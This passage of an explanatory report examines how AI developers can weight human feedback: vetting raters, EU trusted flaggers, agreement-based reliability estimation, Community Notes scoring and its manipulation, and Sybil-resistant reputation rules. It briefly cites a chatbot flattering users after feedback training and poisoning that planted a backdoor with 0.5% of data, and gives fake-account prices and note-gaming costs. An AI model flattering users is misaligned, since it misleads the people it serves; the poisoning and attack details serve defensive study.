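The bigger problem is that many of the questions developers care about have no agreed answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference tasks typically have no "true label", since two raters can legitimately prefer different answers. Suppose the staff write an answer key from their own preferences, and honest raters match it 73% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT raters matched one another. A test that requires at least 16 matches out of 20 would then pass only 34% of these honest raters. The developer could limit the test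 to easy items, such as an answer in the wrong language, but those test little besides attention. The developer also can't judge individual raters by the quality of the trained model, because that quality reflects everyone's combined work and becomes clear only later.

Raters can also be tested for consistency, which needs no answer key. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so removing them did more than reduce noise. A routine quality filter can therefore change what a model learns about harm, though the result doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

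### Hiring and watching expert raters

Suppliers now recruit many raters for their professional expertise. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. These workers include employees facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Much of the work involves more than picking the better of two answers, since developers also pay experts to write detailed criteria for good work in their field.

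One large supplier, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist, Katya, through Mercor's hiring process. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV with her camera on. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, which other workers reviewed.

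Mercor soon cancelled that project and offered Katya another, rating real users' conversations with a chatbot. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. The hiring process had given Mercor good reason to believe that Katya was a real person who could write, but little reason to believe she knew what those learners needed. The briefing began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. An entry test is weak evidence of how carefully someone judges at the end of a shift like that.

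Suppliers and researchers therefore also check the work as it comes in. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, asked raters to compare two responses and explain their choice in writing. A language model scored how specific each explanation was. The researchers reviewed anyone whose explanations it often flagged, and removed confirmed poor raters and all their labels. They also timed raters and discarded rushed work. These checks don't require an answer key, but a rater can easily use a chatbot to write a specific-sounding explanation.

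Several contractors hired to review ChatGPT prompts and help train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs in 2026 for handing their work to AI. Agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors now audit them for this, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

Raters can use AI help without making their judgments worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with a language model produced better preference data than people working alone, particularly on tasks with objective answers. It also found strong biases in the models' own judgments, which differed from one model to another. The harm comes from raters hiding their use of AI. If forty raters secretly paste their tasks into the same chatbot, the developer pays for forty opinions and gets something close to one. *PrivacyAlign* made AI help safer by having raters commit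 to a judgment before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses, after which they could revise.

### Graded entry in live systems

Few live products could run a background check on every user. After the flattery episode, OpenAI said it would in some cases let users who want to give direct feedback try a model before launch, in an "alpha" phase. In the announcement, it mentioned no entry test and did not say whether the volunteers' feedback would train the model. Volunteers are probably keener than most users, but nothing suggests that they would be harder to flatter.

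On the English Wikipedia, almost anyone can edit most articles, but some are open only to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. For the most contested articles, the threshold is usually 30 days and 500 edits. An AI developer could also set requirements by subject, letting anyone vote on answers about recipes but accepting feedback on medicine only from vetted people. However, Wikipedia's volunteers can see which pages attract vandals and protect them, which is harder to do for the obscure subjects that suit someone trying to corrupt a model's training.

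The European Union's trusted flaggers provide figures on how a vetted group's reports fare, although they report illegal posts and do not train models. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, platforms must give priority to reports from organisations that a national regulator has approved. By November 6, 2026, regulators had approved 90 organisations in 22 countries, including child-protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). The platform still decides what to remove, so approval is closer to a high trust weight than to a weight of one, and everyone else's reports still carry some weight.

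The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that applicants for trusted flagger status must show that they have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. Priority covers only the subjects in which an organisation has proved its expertise. HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of a German group that supports victims of online abuse, gives the example of a hate-speech specialist whose report of animal cruelty gets no priority. AI developers could copy this rule by giving a doctor's feedback extra weight on medical answers but ordinary weight on poetry.

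Becoming a trusted flagger takes months and a lot of staff time. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven trusted flaggers for *There is literally zero funding*. One had spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time on its application. HateAid's approval took eight months, and the status brings no money. This process should stop almost any fake applicant, but it also shuts out honest organisations that cannot spare the staff. Regulators can suspend or revoke the status if an organisation's reports prove inaccurate.

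The Commission expects trusted flaggers to be more accurate than average users, but published figures mostly measure how often platforms remove what flaggers report. Platforms removed 28,800 of the 29,640 items (97%) that the French hotline Point de Contact reported in 2025, according to the website Better Internet for Kids. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of only 64% for intimate images shared without consent. Platforms removed 64.5% of the 420 items that HateAid reported, but they never replied to a quarter of its reports. Where they announced a decision, they removed 91%. HateAid's apparent accuracy therefore depends heavily on how one counts unanswered reports. Another French flagger, e-Enfance (2026), found six levels of compliance among the services it reports to, so a low removal rate may reflect a platform's poor compliance rather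 than the flagger's mistakes.

Comparisons between vetted people and ordinary users have mixed results. The Slovak organisation digiQ found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content reported through expert channels, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the general channel, while TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up.

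INACH (2026), a network of groups that monitor online hate, ran a larger exercise with more than 2,000 cases. Its members reported some posts as ordinary users and others as "trusted partners", a status that platforms grant voluntarily, separate from the EU scheme. Facebook removed 60% of the posts that members reported as ordinary users and 35% of those they reported as partners. Instagram removed 39% and 17%. Only TikTok clearly favoured partners, removing 67% of the posts they reported, compared with 62% for ordinary users. The partners may have reported harder cases. They may also have gained their status through reputation, which is how platforms and others often choose members of voluntary schemes, according to *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026).

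None of these figures shows that vetted reporters are more accurate. To find out, independent lawyers would have to judge a sample of both kinds of report without knowing who sent them.

### Fake accounts and dishonest insiders

A closed list is very effective against mass fake accounts, because opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. The attacker has to get onto the list, or corrupt or impersonate someone already on it.

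A single rater can have a lot of influence. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. If the 40 raters had shared the work equally, each would have judged about 830 prompts, or 2.5% of the data. In one experiment, corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor. A bribed rater, or someone who bought or stole a rater's login, could have exceeded that share alone, and usually no other rater would have seen the same items.

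Using several raters for each item reduces the danger. If three people choose between two answers and the majority wins, a dishonest rater decides the result only when the other two disagree. With 73% agreement, that happens on 27% of items, whereas a rater working alone decides every item. The dishonest rater can still sway ambiguous questions, where a slanted judgment is hardest to detect, and the developer pays for three times as many judgments. *PrivacyAlign* collected at least two judgments for each training item and asked for more when there was no clear majority.

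A source may also have interests that no entry test measures. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted-flagger status and gain the right to ask national authorities to order content removals. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations objected, arguing that platforms would treat the agency's reports as orders. The Commission's draft guidelines advise against giving the status to authorities that can issue such orders. An AI developer would face a similar problem with a vetted customer large enough to threaten to leave.

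Extra raters and conflict-of-interest rules do not help with a blind spot that the whole group shares, as the InstructGPT raters' instructions about humility suggest. Feedback from outside the list can help expose one, so a developer has reason to keep some role for ordinary users. InstructGPT's customers, for example, wrote about 80% of the prompts behind the reward model, with a limit of 200 per user, and hired raters judged the answers. Customers could influence which subjects the model learned about, but they could not rate the answers. An attacker like the one Hillel and colleagues studied could have submitted misleading prompts, but would have needed a vetted rater to approve the false answer.

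Under this arrangement, raters have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the raters may guess wrong. The arrangement is also too slow for a fast training cycle like Cursor's, where vetted people could judge only a sample. The developer might use that sample to check what everyone else's feedback has taught the model before releasing it.

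## How can a system tell who is reliable without knowing the right answers?

A system can estimate how reliable people are by comparing their answers with one another's. This requires no answer key and little staff time, so a developer can apply it to far more people than its staff could vet. It works well when several people judge the same items and make their mistakes independently, but fails when many of them share a mistake, because their agreement then looks like accuracy.

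### What a vote is worth when accuracy is known

Suppose first that the developer already knows how accurate each rater is. Three raters choose between answers A and B. The one who is right 90% of the time picks A, and the two who are each right 60% of the time pick B. B would win a simple majority vote.

If A is the right answer, the chance of seeing these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both answers looked equally likely before the vote, A is now four times as likely as B, so the lone rater has an 80% chance of being right.

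In general, a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the answer they pick by p/(1 − p). Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds, so each vote can carry a weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. The 90% rater has a weight of 2.20 and the 60% raters have 0.41 each, so it would take six of them to outvote the better rater. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that this log-odds rule is the best possible one if raters err independently and their accuracies are known.

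A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. Below 50% accuracy the weight turns negative, and a rater who is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.20. This rater is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, because the system can reverse their votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that such weights can cause problems in practice even though they are mathematically optimal. With user feedback, for example, an attacker who realises the system is reversing their votes can start voting the other way. A developer can prevent this by never letting a weight fall below zero.

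The rule also works badly when the system overestimates a rater's accuracy. If the system estimates 99% accuracy for someone who is right 60% of the time, that person's weight rises from 0.41 to 4.60, and they can then outvote two excellent raters.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Developers rarely know anyone's accuracy in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the standard solution. They were working on errors in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method has four steps:

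1. Guess the right answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of error.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors. The result for each question is a probability, such as 80% for A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. An answer with a probability of 80% counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B.

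If the three raters from the earlier example answer a very large number of questions, in the first round the best rater agrees with the majority 82% of the time and the weaker two agree with it 76% of the time. These figures overstate the weaker raters' accuracy, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. In the second round, the estimates are 78% and 70%. They approach the true values of 90% and 60% only after hundreds of rounds. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". This case is unfavourable because there are only three raters, and two of them are not much better than chance.

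The method can succeed without an answer key because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate people do. Take questions with two possible answers, and raters who are equally likely to err in either direction. If raters i and j agree on a share a of the questions, then

2a − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

In the example, the best rater agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the best rater and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Multiplying the equations for the best rater's two pairs and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 for the best rater, so p is 90%.

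The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make p 10%. If every rater were wrong as often as they now seem to be right, the agreement rates would be the same, so the method has to assume that most raters do better than chance. The calculation also depends on telling 52% agreement from 50%, which takes about 2,500 shared questions. Better raters, or more of them, reduce that number considerably.

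Dawid and Skene's full method records each rater's errors in a table, with a separate error rate for each true answer, which reveals habits that a single accuracy figure would miss. Someone who always presses thumbs-up will be "right" about every good answer, but their vote gets no weight because they are just as likely to press it for a bad one.

### When raters share their mistakes

The calculations so far multiply probabilities, which is valid only if raters err independently. Suppose three of five raters always give the same answer, perhaps because one person controls all three accounts, and this answer is right 60% of the time. The other two work independently and are each right 90% of the time.

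The three accounts never disagree. Independent raters would agree that consistently only if they were always right, so the method estimates the accounts' accuracy at about 100%. Each careful rater matches them on 58% of questions and so gets an estimated accuracy of 58%. This ranking is backwards, and it does more damage than a majority vote would because the accounts' false reputation carries over to other questions. If only one of the three accounts votes and both careful raters oppose it, a majority vote would side with the careful raters, but the weighted system sides with the fake account.

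This can happen without anyone cheating, as the sincere votes for ChatGPT's flattering answers suggest. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies judges who assess experts by how often they expect to agree with them. A judge who is right 90% of the time expects to agree with a 90%-accurate expert on 82% of questions and with a 60%-accurate expert on 58%, and so ranks them correctly. A judge who is right only 40% of the time expects to agree with them on 42% and 48% of questions, respectively, and so prefers the worse expert.

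Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids this dependence on the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by a consistency score, based for example on whether the rater gives the same answer on a later day or when the options are reordered. This would catch people who have no settled view, but it could miss attackers and raters with a fixed bias, since both can be perfectly consistent.

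Peer prediction tries to influence what people report by rewarding each person according to how well their report helps predict another person's. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005). Someone who notices a real bug in a program has reason to think that another careful reader will notice it too, so they can expect a reward for reporting it honestly. But honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest. If everyone else picks the longer answer regardless of quality, each person is rewarded for doing the same. *How Humans Help LLMs* argues more broadly for designing better incentives for raters, since most other research tries to clean up their data afterwards.

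### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, is a large public example of a system built to handle like-minded majorities. It has to judge contributions from a politically divided crowd without knowing the right answers, although it does not train a language model. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes and submitted 126.9 million ratings, and that 7.9% of the notes had "helpful" status. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar programmes.

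X's software assumes that each rating is roughly

r = μ + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty that discourages large values. Nobody labels a person or a note as left-wing or right-wing. The software infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, and the scale usually turns out to match political orientation. A note can appear publicly if its estimated quality is above 0.40 and its own viewpoint is not too extreme.

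For one note, this amounts to plotting the ratings against the raters' viewpoints and drawing the best straight line through them. The slope is the note's viewpoint. The height of the line at a neutral viewpoint, minus μ and the raters' leniency, is its quality. The table shows a simplified calculation for raters at viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5. It sets both μ and leniency at 0.17 and applies the penalties from X's published method separately to each rating. (X's live system scales the penalties differently.)

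| Ratings | Estimated quality | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides rate the note helpful | 0.57 | Yes |
| One side rates it helpful, the other does not rate it | 0.28 | No |
| One side rates it helpful, the other not helpful | 0.14 | No |

A note with unanimous support from only one side still scores too low, however many people on that side rate it. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the software attributes much of the one-sided support to a shared viewpoint. Dawid and Skene's method has no term for viewpoint, so if one side were large enough, the method would treat that side's opinion as the truth and the other side as unreliable.

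### Giving more influence to raters who track quality

Once X's formula has allowed for viewpoint, every rater has the same influence on a note's quality score. Goyal, Arora and Goel, at Stanford, changed this by replacing "note quality" in the formula with ρ × note quality, where ρ is a separate number for each rater. It measures how strongly a person's ratings rise and fall with the quality that everyone's ratings imply, after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint:

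ρ = (A + λ) / (B + λ), or zero if this is negative

The software computes A by multiplying what is left of each of the person's ratings by the quality of the note they rated, then adding the results. B is the sum of the squared qualities of those notes. The constant λ keeps ρ near 1 until there is enough evidence to move it. For someone who rates at random, A stays near zero while B grows, so ρ shrinks with every rating.

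The simpler approach of trusting predictable raters was a mistake because it gave more influence to people with extreme viewpoints. Partisans who always support their own side are very predictable. Goyal and colleagues found almost no relationship between ρ and extremity.

They tested ρ on 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most people's influence hardly changed: the median rater had a ρ of 1.01, while the lowest 1% had 0.48 or less. ρ also seems to reflect a real trait, at least in active users. When the researchers estimated a simplified version of it from two random halves of each person's ratings, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

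The new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's formula. However, the researchers had no true quality scores, so they measured accuracy by comparing each method's early estimates with its own later ones. They acknowledge that a method that quickly settled on a wrong answer would have done well on this test. They therefore ran a second test on simulated ratings, where they knew the true quality of every note. The new method's error was 26% lower than that of X's formula with 30% bad raters, and about 6% lower with none.

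Resistance to attack improved less. The researchers simulated 100 groups of like-minded raters who gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. They measured how far the scores of the targeted notes moved, using the average squared change:

| Raters per group | Movement under X's formula | Movement with ρ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 28.9% |
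| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31.4% |

So most of the damage remained in every case. The simulated attackers were real accounts with established records, and they could use up those records attacking their targets. It was much easier to detect a cruder attack in which raters voted at random, along partisan lines or always "helpful". When 1,000 raters did this, their average ρ fell to 0.475, compared with 1.00 for honest raters.

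An expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss keeps a high ρ only if later ratings move toward the expert's. Otherwise, the expert looks like a poor rater.

### New accounts and faked agreement

X's software has little evidence about new raters, so its penalty keeps their estimated viewpoints close to zero, in effect treating them as neutral. This prevents wild guesses from a handful of ratings, but it also gives newcomers a lot of influence. When a rater's viewpoint is zero, the viewpoint term in the formula is zero too, so the software can't attribute any of their support to partisanship. In the simplified calculation above, unanimous support from one side gave a note a quality of 0.28. The same support from apparently neutral accounts would give it 0.57, enough to pass.

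Goyal and colleagues' method shares this weakness, because new raters also start with the normal ρ of 1. The researchers point out that a platform could start them at zero and make them earn influence. New notes would then probably take longer to get reliable scores.

Accounts with a longer history can also deceive the system, because it infers their viewpoints from ratings they choose themselves. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, studied accounts that pretend to hold different views and then all support the same note. Among notes with below-median quality scores, up to 10.7% could cross the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings, though none of the very worst notes could. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to register the accounts.

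These figures apply only to the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and only if nobody else rates the note in the meantime. A note that appears publicly attracts more ratings and can stop being shown. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The last rule barely hinders this attack because the attacking accounts already appear to be on both sides.

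In response to the research, X added a second score that uses only ratings it requested from contributors, so attackers can't choose which notes to target. X withholds a note if this score differs too much from the main one. If X asked a random 1% of accounts about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. An AI developer could similarly ask randomly chosen users to judge particular answers. But those users would have to see answers to other people's prompts, which raises privacy problems and loses the advantage of asking the person who wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted.

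Attackers can also suppress good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of X's published code on simulated ratings. The code includes a filter that removes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked well while bad raters were rare. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it stopped working, and the system published no helpful notes. By then the bad raters had shifted the consensus that the filter used to identify them.

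A coordinated group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block them all, or as little as 5% when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. X's data from June 2025 covered about 1.15 million raters, so even 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. Blocking all of one side's notes is therefore much harder than getting a single bad note published. But Truong and colleagues also found that the software failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in most simulations where everyone was honest. Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects against manipulation partly because very few notes get published.

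*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025 X has run a second scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings once the main model has scored them. It also notes that nobody has formally worked out what this kind of ranking guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment.

### Estimating reliability while training a language model

Several recent methods use these ideas in preference training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of answers. Each person could prefer either answer or call a tie. The team estimated each person's reliability and the most likely verdict on each pair. They then trained models with DPO and similar methods, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters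 agreed.

They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a length-adjusted score of 38.3%, up from 35.6% with ordinary DPO. Most of this gain came from estimating reliability, since the score was only 35.8% without that step. On a harder benchmark, the Llama model's score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

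The method also changed which pairs the models learned from, because the team dropped ties from training. It classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. Some of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgment on every pair as coming from one person, the second from another, and so on. The improvements on that dataset therefore show little about whether the method can identify reliable individuals.

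Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item, which rarely happens in a live product, where each user sees different answers. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by using the model in training as the second opinion. Their method calculates the probability that a rater's label is correct as

c = qη / (qη + (1 − q)(1 − η))

where η is the rater's estimated reliability and q is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's preferred answer being better. This is the log-odds rule with two voters, the rater and the model. The average of c over all of a rater's labels becomes the new estimate of their reliability.

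On MultiPref, the method raised the same Llama model's length-adjusted score from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The largest gain, 7.0 points, was on data with no information about individual raters, so it came from down-weighting doubtful labels rather than doubtful raters. The method also tracked reliability closely in a test with two artificial annotators, one of which became progressively noisier.

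Using the model to judge its teachers is risky when it learns from corrections. In ordinary DPO, a label pulls the model towards the preferred answer with a strength proportional to 1 − q, so surprising labels teach it the most. With Cao and colleagues' formula the strength is proportional to c − q. For a rater with 90% reliability, the difference is large:

| Model's probability that the rater is right | Strength of the pull, compared with ordinary DPO |
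|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% |

The model therefore learns least from people who contradict it when it is most confident. This helps if those people are wrong, but if they are right, the model is less likely to correct its mistake, and their reliability scores still fall. Cao and colleagues warn that the method may fail if the model starts out badly misaligned. They saw no such failure in their experiments, but those all began with models that already had good preferences.

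Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed a method specifically for live users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li propose taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, then checking how often each user picks the stronger model's answer:

P(picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(m − ½)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention, and m is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If m is 74%, a user with attentiveness 0.2 will pick it about 55% of the time. The users don't have to see the same answers.

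Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices between two answers, and trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one test, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67%. The gain in other tests ranged from one to six points. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

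The method assumes that all attentive users would favour the stronger model equally often. A person who dislikes that model's style for good reason would look careless, and an attacker could look reliable by choosing sensibly on every subject except one. The method also needs far more feedback than most people give. Over nine weeks, the Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied pressed a thumb button only about once for every two people. Users may respond more often when a product asks them to choose, but many would still make far fewer than 50 choices, and the model's developer would have to give them a default weight.

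## Can influence be earned over time without letting fake accounts in?

A developer must give some default weight to people who have barely voted. A high default lets an attacker open new accounts and use them straight away, while a low one gives honest newcomers almost no say. Reputation systems start newcomers at a low weight and raise it as their feedback proves useful, and some come with proofs that a given number of fake accounts can do only limited damage. However, an honest person would have to give far more feedback than most people ever do before their votes counted in full. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so protection still depends on how much money or effort it takes to open an account.

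### What a cap per account buys

The simplest limit is a cap on how many votes from one account can count towards each update of the model. If the cap is C and an account casts v votes, the developer can give each vote a weight of

w = min(1, C / v)

Suppose an attacker casts 200 poisoned votes from one account, as many as Hillel and colleagues used in their first test. With a cap of 5, each vote has a weight of 0.025, and together they count as 5. But the attacker can restore the full 200 by spreading the votes over 40 accounts. In general,

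cost of the attack = (number of votes / C) × price of an account

Fake accounts have a market price. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what vendors charged over a year to get an account past SMS verification, where a platform texts a code to a phone number.

| Country | Average price per verification | Price of 40 |
|---|---|---|
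| Japan | $4.93 | $197 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $130 |
| United States | $0.26 | $10 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $4 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $3 |

If a service lets people register in one country and use the account in another, as Facebook and Instagram do, an attacker would pick a cheap country. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. At the lower rate, getting 40 working accounts would take about 190 attempts and cost only about $50 at the average US price. If the developer counted only subscribers who pay $20 a month, the attack would cost $800.

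A tighter cap makes an attack more expensive but takes more influence from honest enthusiasts. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the 100 who voted forty times each held 82% of the total weight. A cap of 5 cuts their share to 36%, but it also reduces 4,900 votes to the equivalent of 1,400. Some of those enthusiasts may have the unusual tastes that help a recommender system most. (Federated learning often caps the size of each contribution to the model instead, which raises different questions.)

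Attackers can also pay real people. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) describes businesses that offered discounts in exchange for Yelp reviews. It proposes converting each rating into a rank among that person's other ratings, so that five stars from someone who has rated nothing else has little effect. This weakens bought ratings because most people rate few things, but it weakens honest newcomers' ratings for the same reason.

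### Why a rule can't simply ignore fake accounts

Ideally, an attacker would gain nothing by splitting one account into many. Researchers call a reputation rule with this property Sybil-proof. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of who has rated whom. An attacker can copy the whole pattern with fake accounts, putting their own account in the place of the most trusted person, and the rule must then give both the same score. To avoid this, the developer needs a starting point that an attacker can't copy, such as a few people it already trusts.

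Even then, complete protection leaves almost nobody with any weight. Suppose Ana is reading restaurant reviews on a site where people list their friends. Her friends Ben and Cleo have each written one, and so has Dan, who is friends with both of them. Dan may be a real person, or he may be a second account that one of them created and linked to the other. If a second account must never help Ben or Cleo, Dan's weight has to be zero. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues point out that in real networks nearly everyone is in Dan's position.

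They therefore settled for limiting an attacker's total weight. Their system treats each friendship as a pipe that can carry one unit, and sets each rater's weight to the amount that can flow from them to the person reading the reviews. An attacker with three links to honest people can send at most three units, however many accounts they create behind those links. This assumes that attackers find it hard to befriend honest people. Chatbot users don't usually list their friends, but a developer may know which users share a company workspace.

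Payments can also serve as links. In markets where AI agents buy services, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by tracing payments outward from each buyer's trusted network. The study used 66 million transactions recorded over 157 days. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard rule based on similarity between buyers. But all the transactions together were worth only $6.1 million, so that cost was at most about $1.2 million.

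Without such limits, fake feedback can make up most of a reputation system's data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined an open reputation system for AI agents and removed feedback from suspected Sybil accounts, which it identified by signs such as a shared source of funds. The main effect was that many agents had no feedback left, and therefore no reputation.

### Rewarding sources that turn out to be right

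None of these limits takes into account whether a source's feedback was any good. If the developer eventually learns the right answers, it can use them to adjust the weights. The standard method is called multiplicative weights, and Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, builds on it. After each question, every source's weight changes as follows:

w ← w · (1 + ε(ℓ̄ − ℓ))

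Here ℓ is the source's loss (how wrong it was), ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss of all the sources, and ε sets how fast the weights change. Weight shifts from sources that did worse than average to those that did better.

A simpler version shows why this works even when most sources are hostile. Start every source at 1, follow the weighted majority, and halve the weight of each source that gets a question wrong. Whenever the majority errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to three quarters or less. A source that has made m errors still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. With N sources, the number of errors k that the majority makes therefore satisfies

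N · (3/4)^k ≥ (1/2)^m, which gives k ≤ 2.41 · (m + log₂ N)

If one of 1,000 sources is always right, the weighted majority errs at most 24 times. If there are a million sources, it errs at most 48 times. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of sources, so an attacker must add a very large number of fake accounts to raise it even slightly.

However, this method requires every source to answer every question and the developer to find out the right answer each time. The equal starting weights are also a weakness, because the hostile accounts outvote the good source until they have made enough errors. Later arrivals can do the same if each starts with a weight of 1.

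### The Influence Limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) dealt with the starting weights by giving each newcomer a tiny allowance of influence. The system predicts how much a particular person, the target, will like an item such as a film. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each one shifts the prediction. If the target later rates the film, the system can check whether each shift improved or worsened the prediction.

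Every rater has a reputation R, which starts at c/n. The developer chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the total damage it is willing to accept. When someone rates an item, the system applies only a fraction β of the change that their rating would normally cause:

β = min(1, R)

After the target has rated the item, the system updates the rater's reputation:

R ← R + β · (loss without the rating − loss if the rating had counted in full)

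The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a rating that counted in full could do at most 1 unit of damage. Scaling the rating by β limits the damage to β, which is never more than R. A rater's reputation can therefore fall to zero but never below it, so their total damage can't exceed the good they have done plus the starting allowance of c/n.

This makes the system (n, c)-robust, meaning an attacker with at most n fake accounts can't cause more than c units of immediate damage in total across all items. With c = 1, the whole attack does no more net harm to the target than one completely wrong prediction. The proof makes only mild technical assumptions about the attack, and none about how many raters are honest. Raters who want as much influence as possible also do best by rating honestly, as Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

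### How long an honest newcomer has to wait

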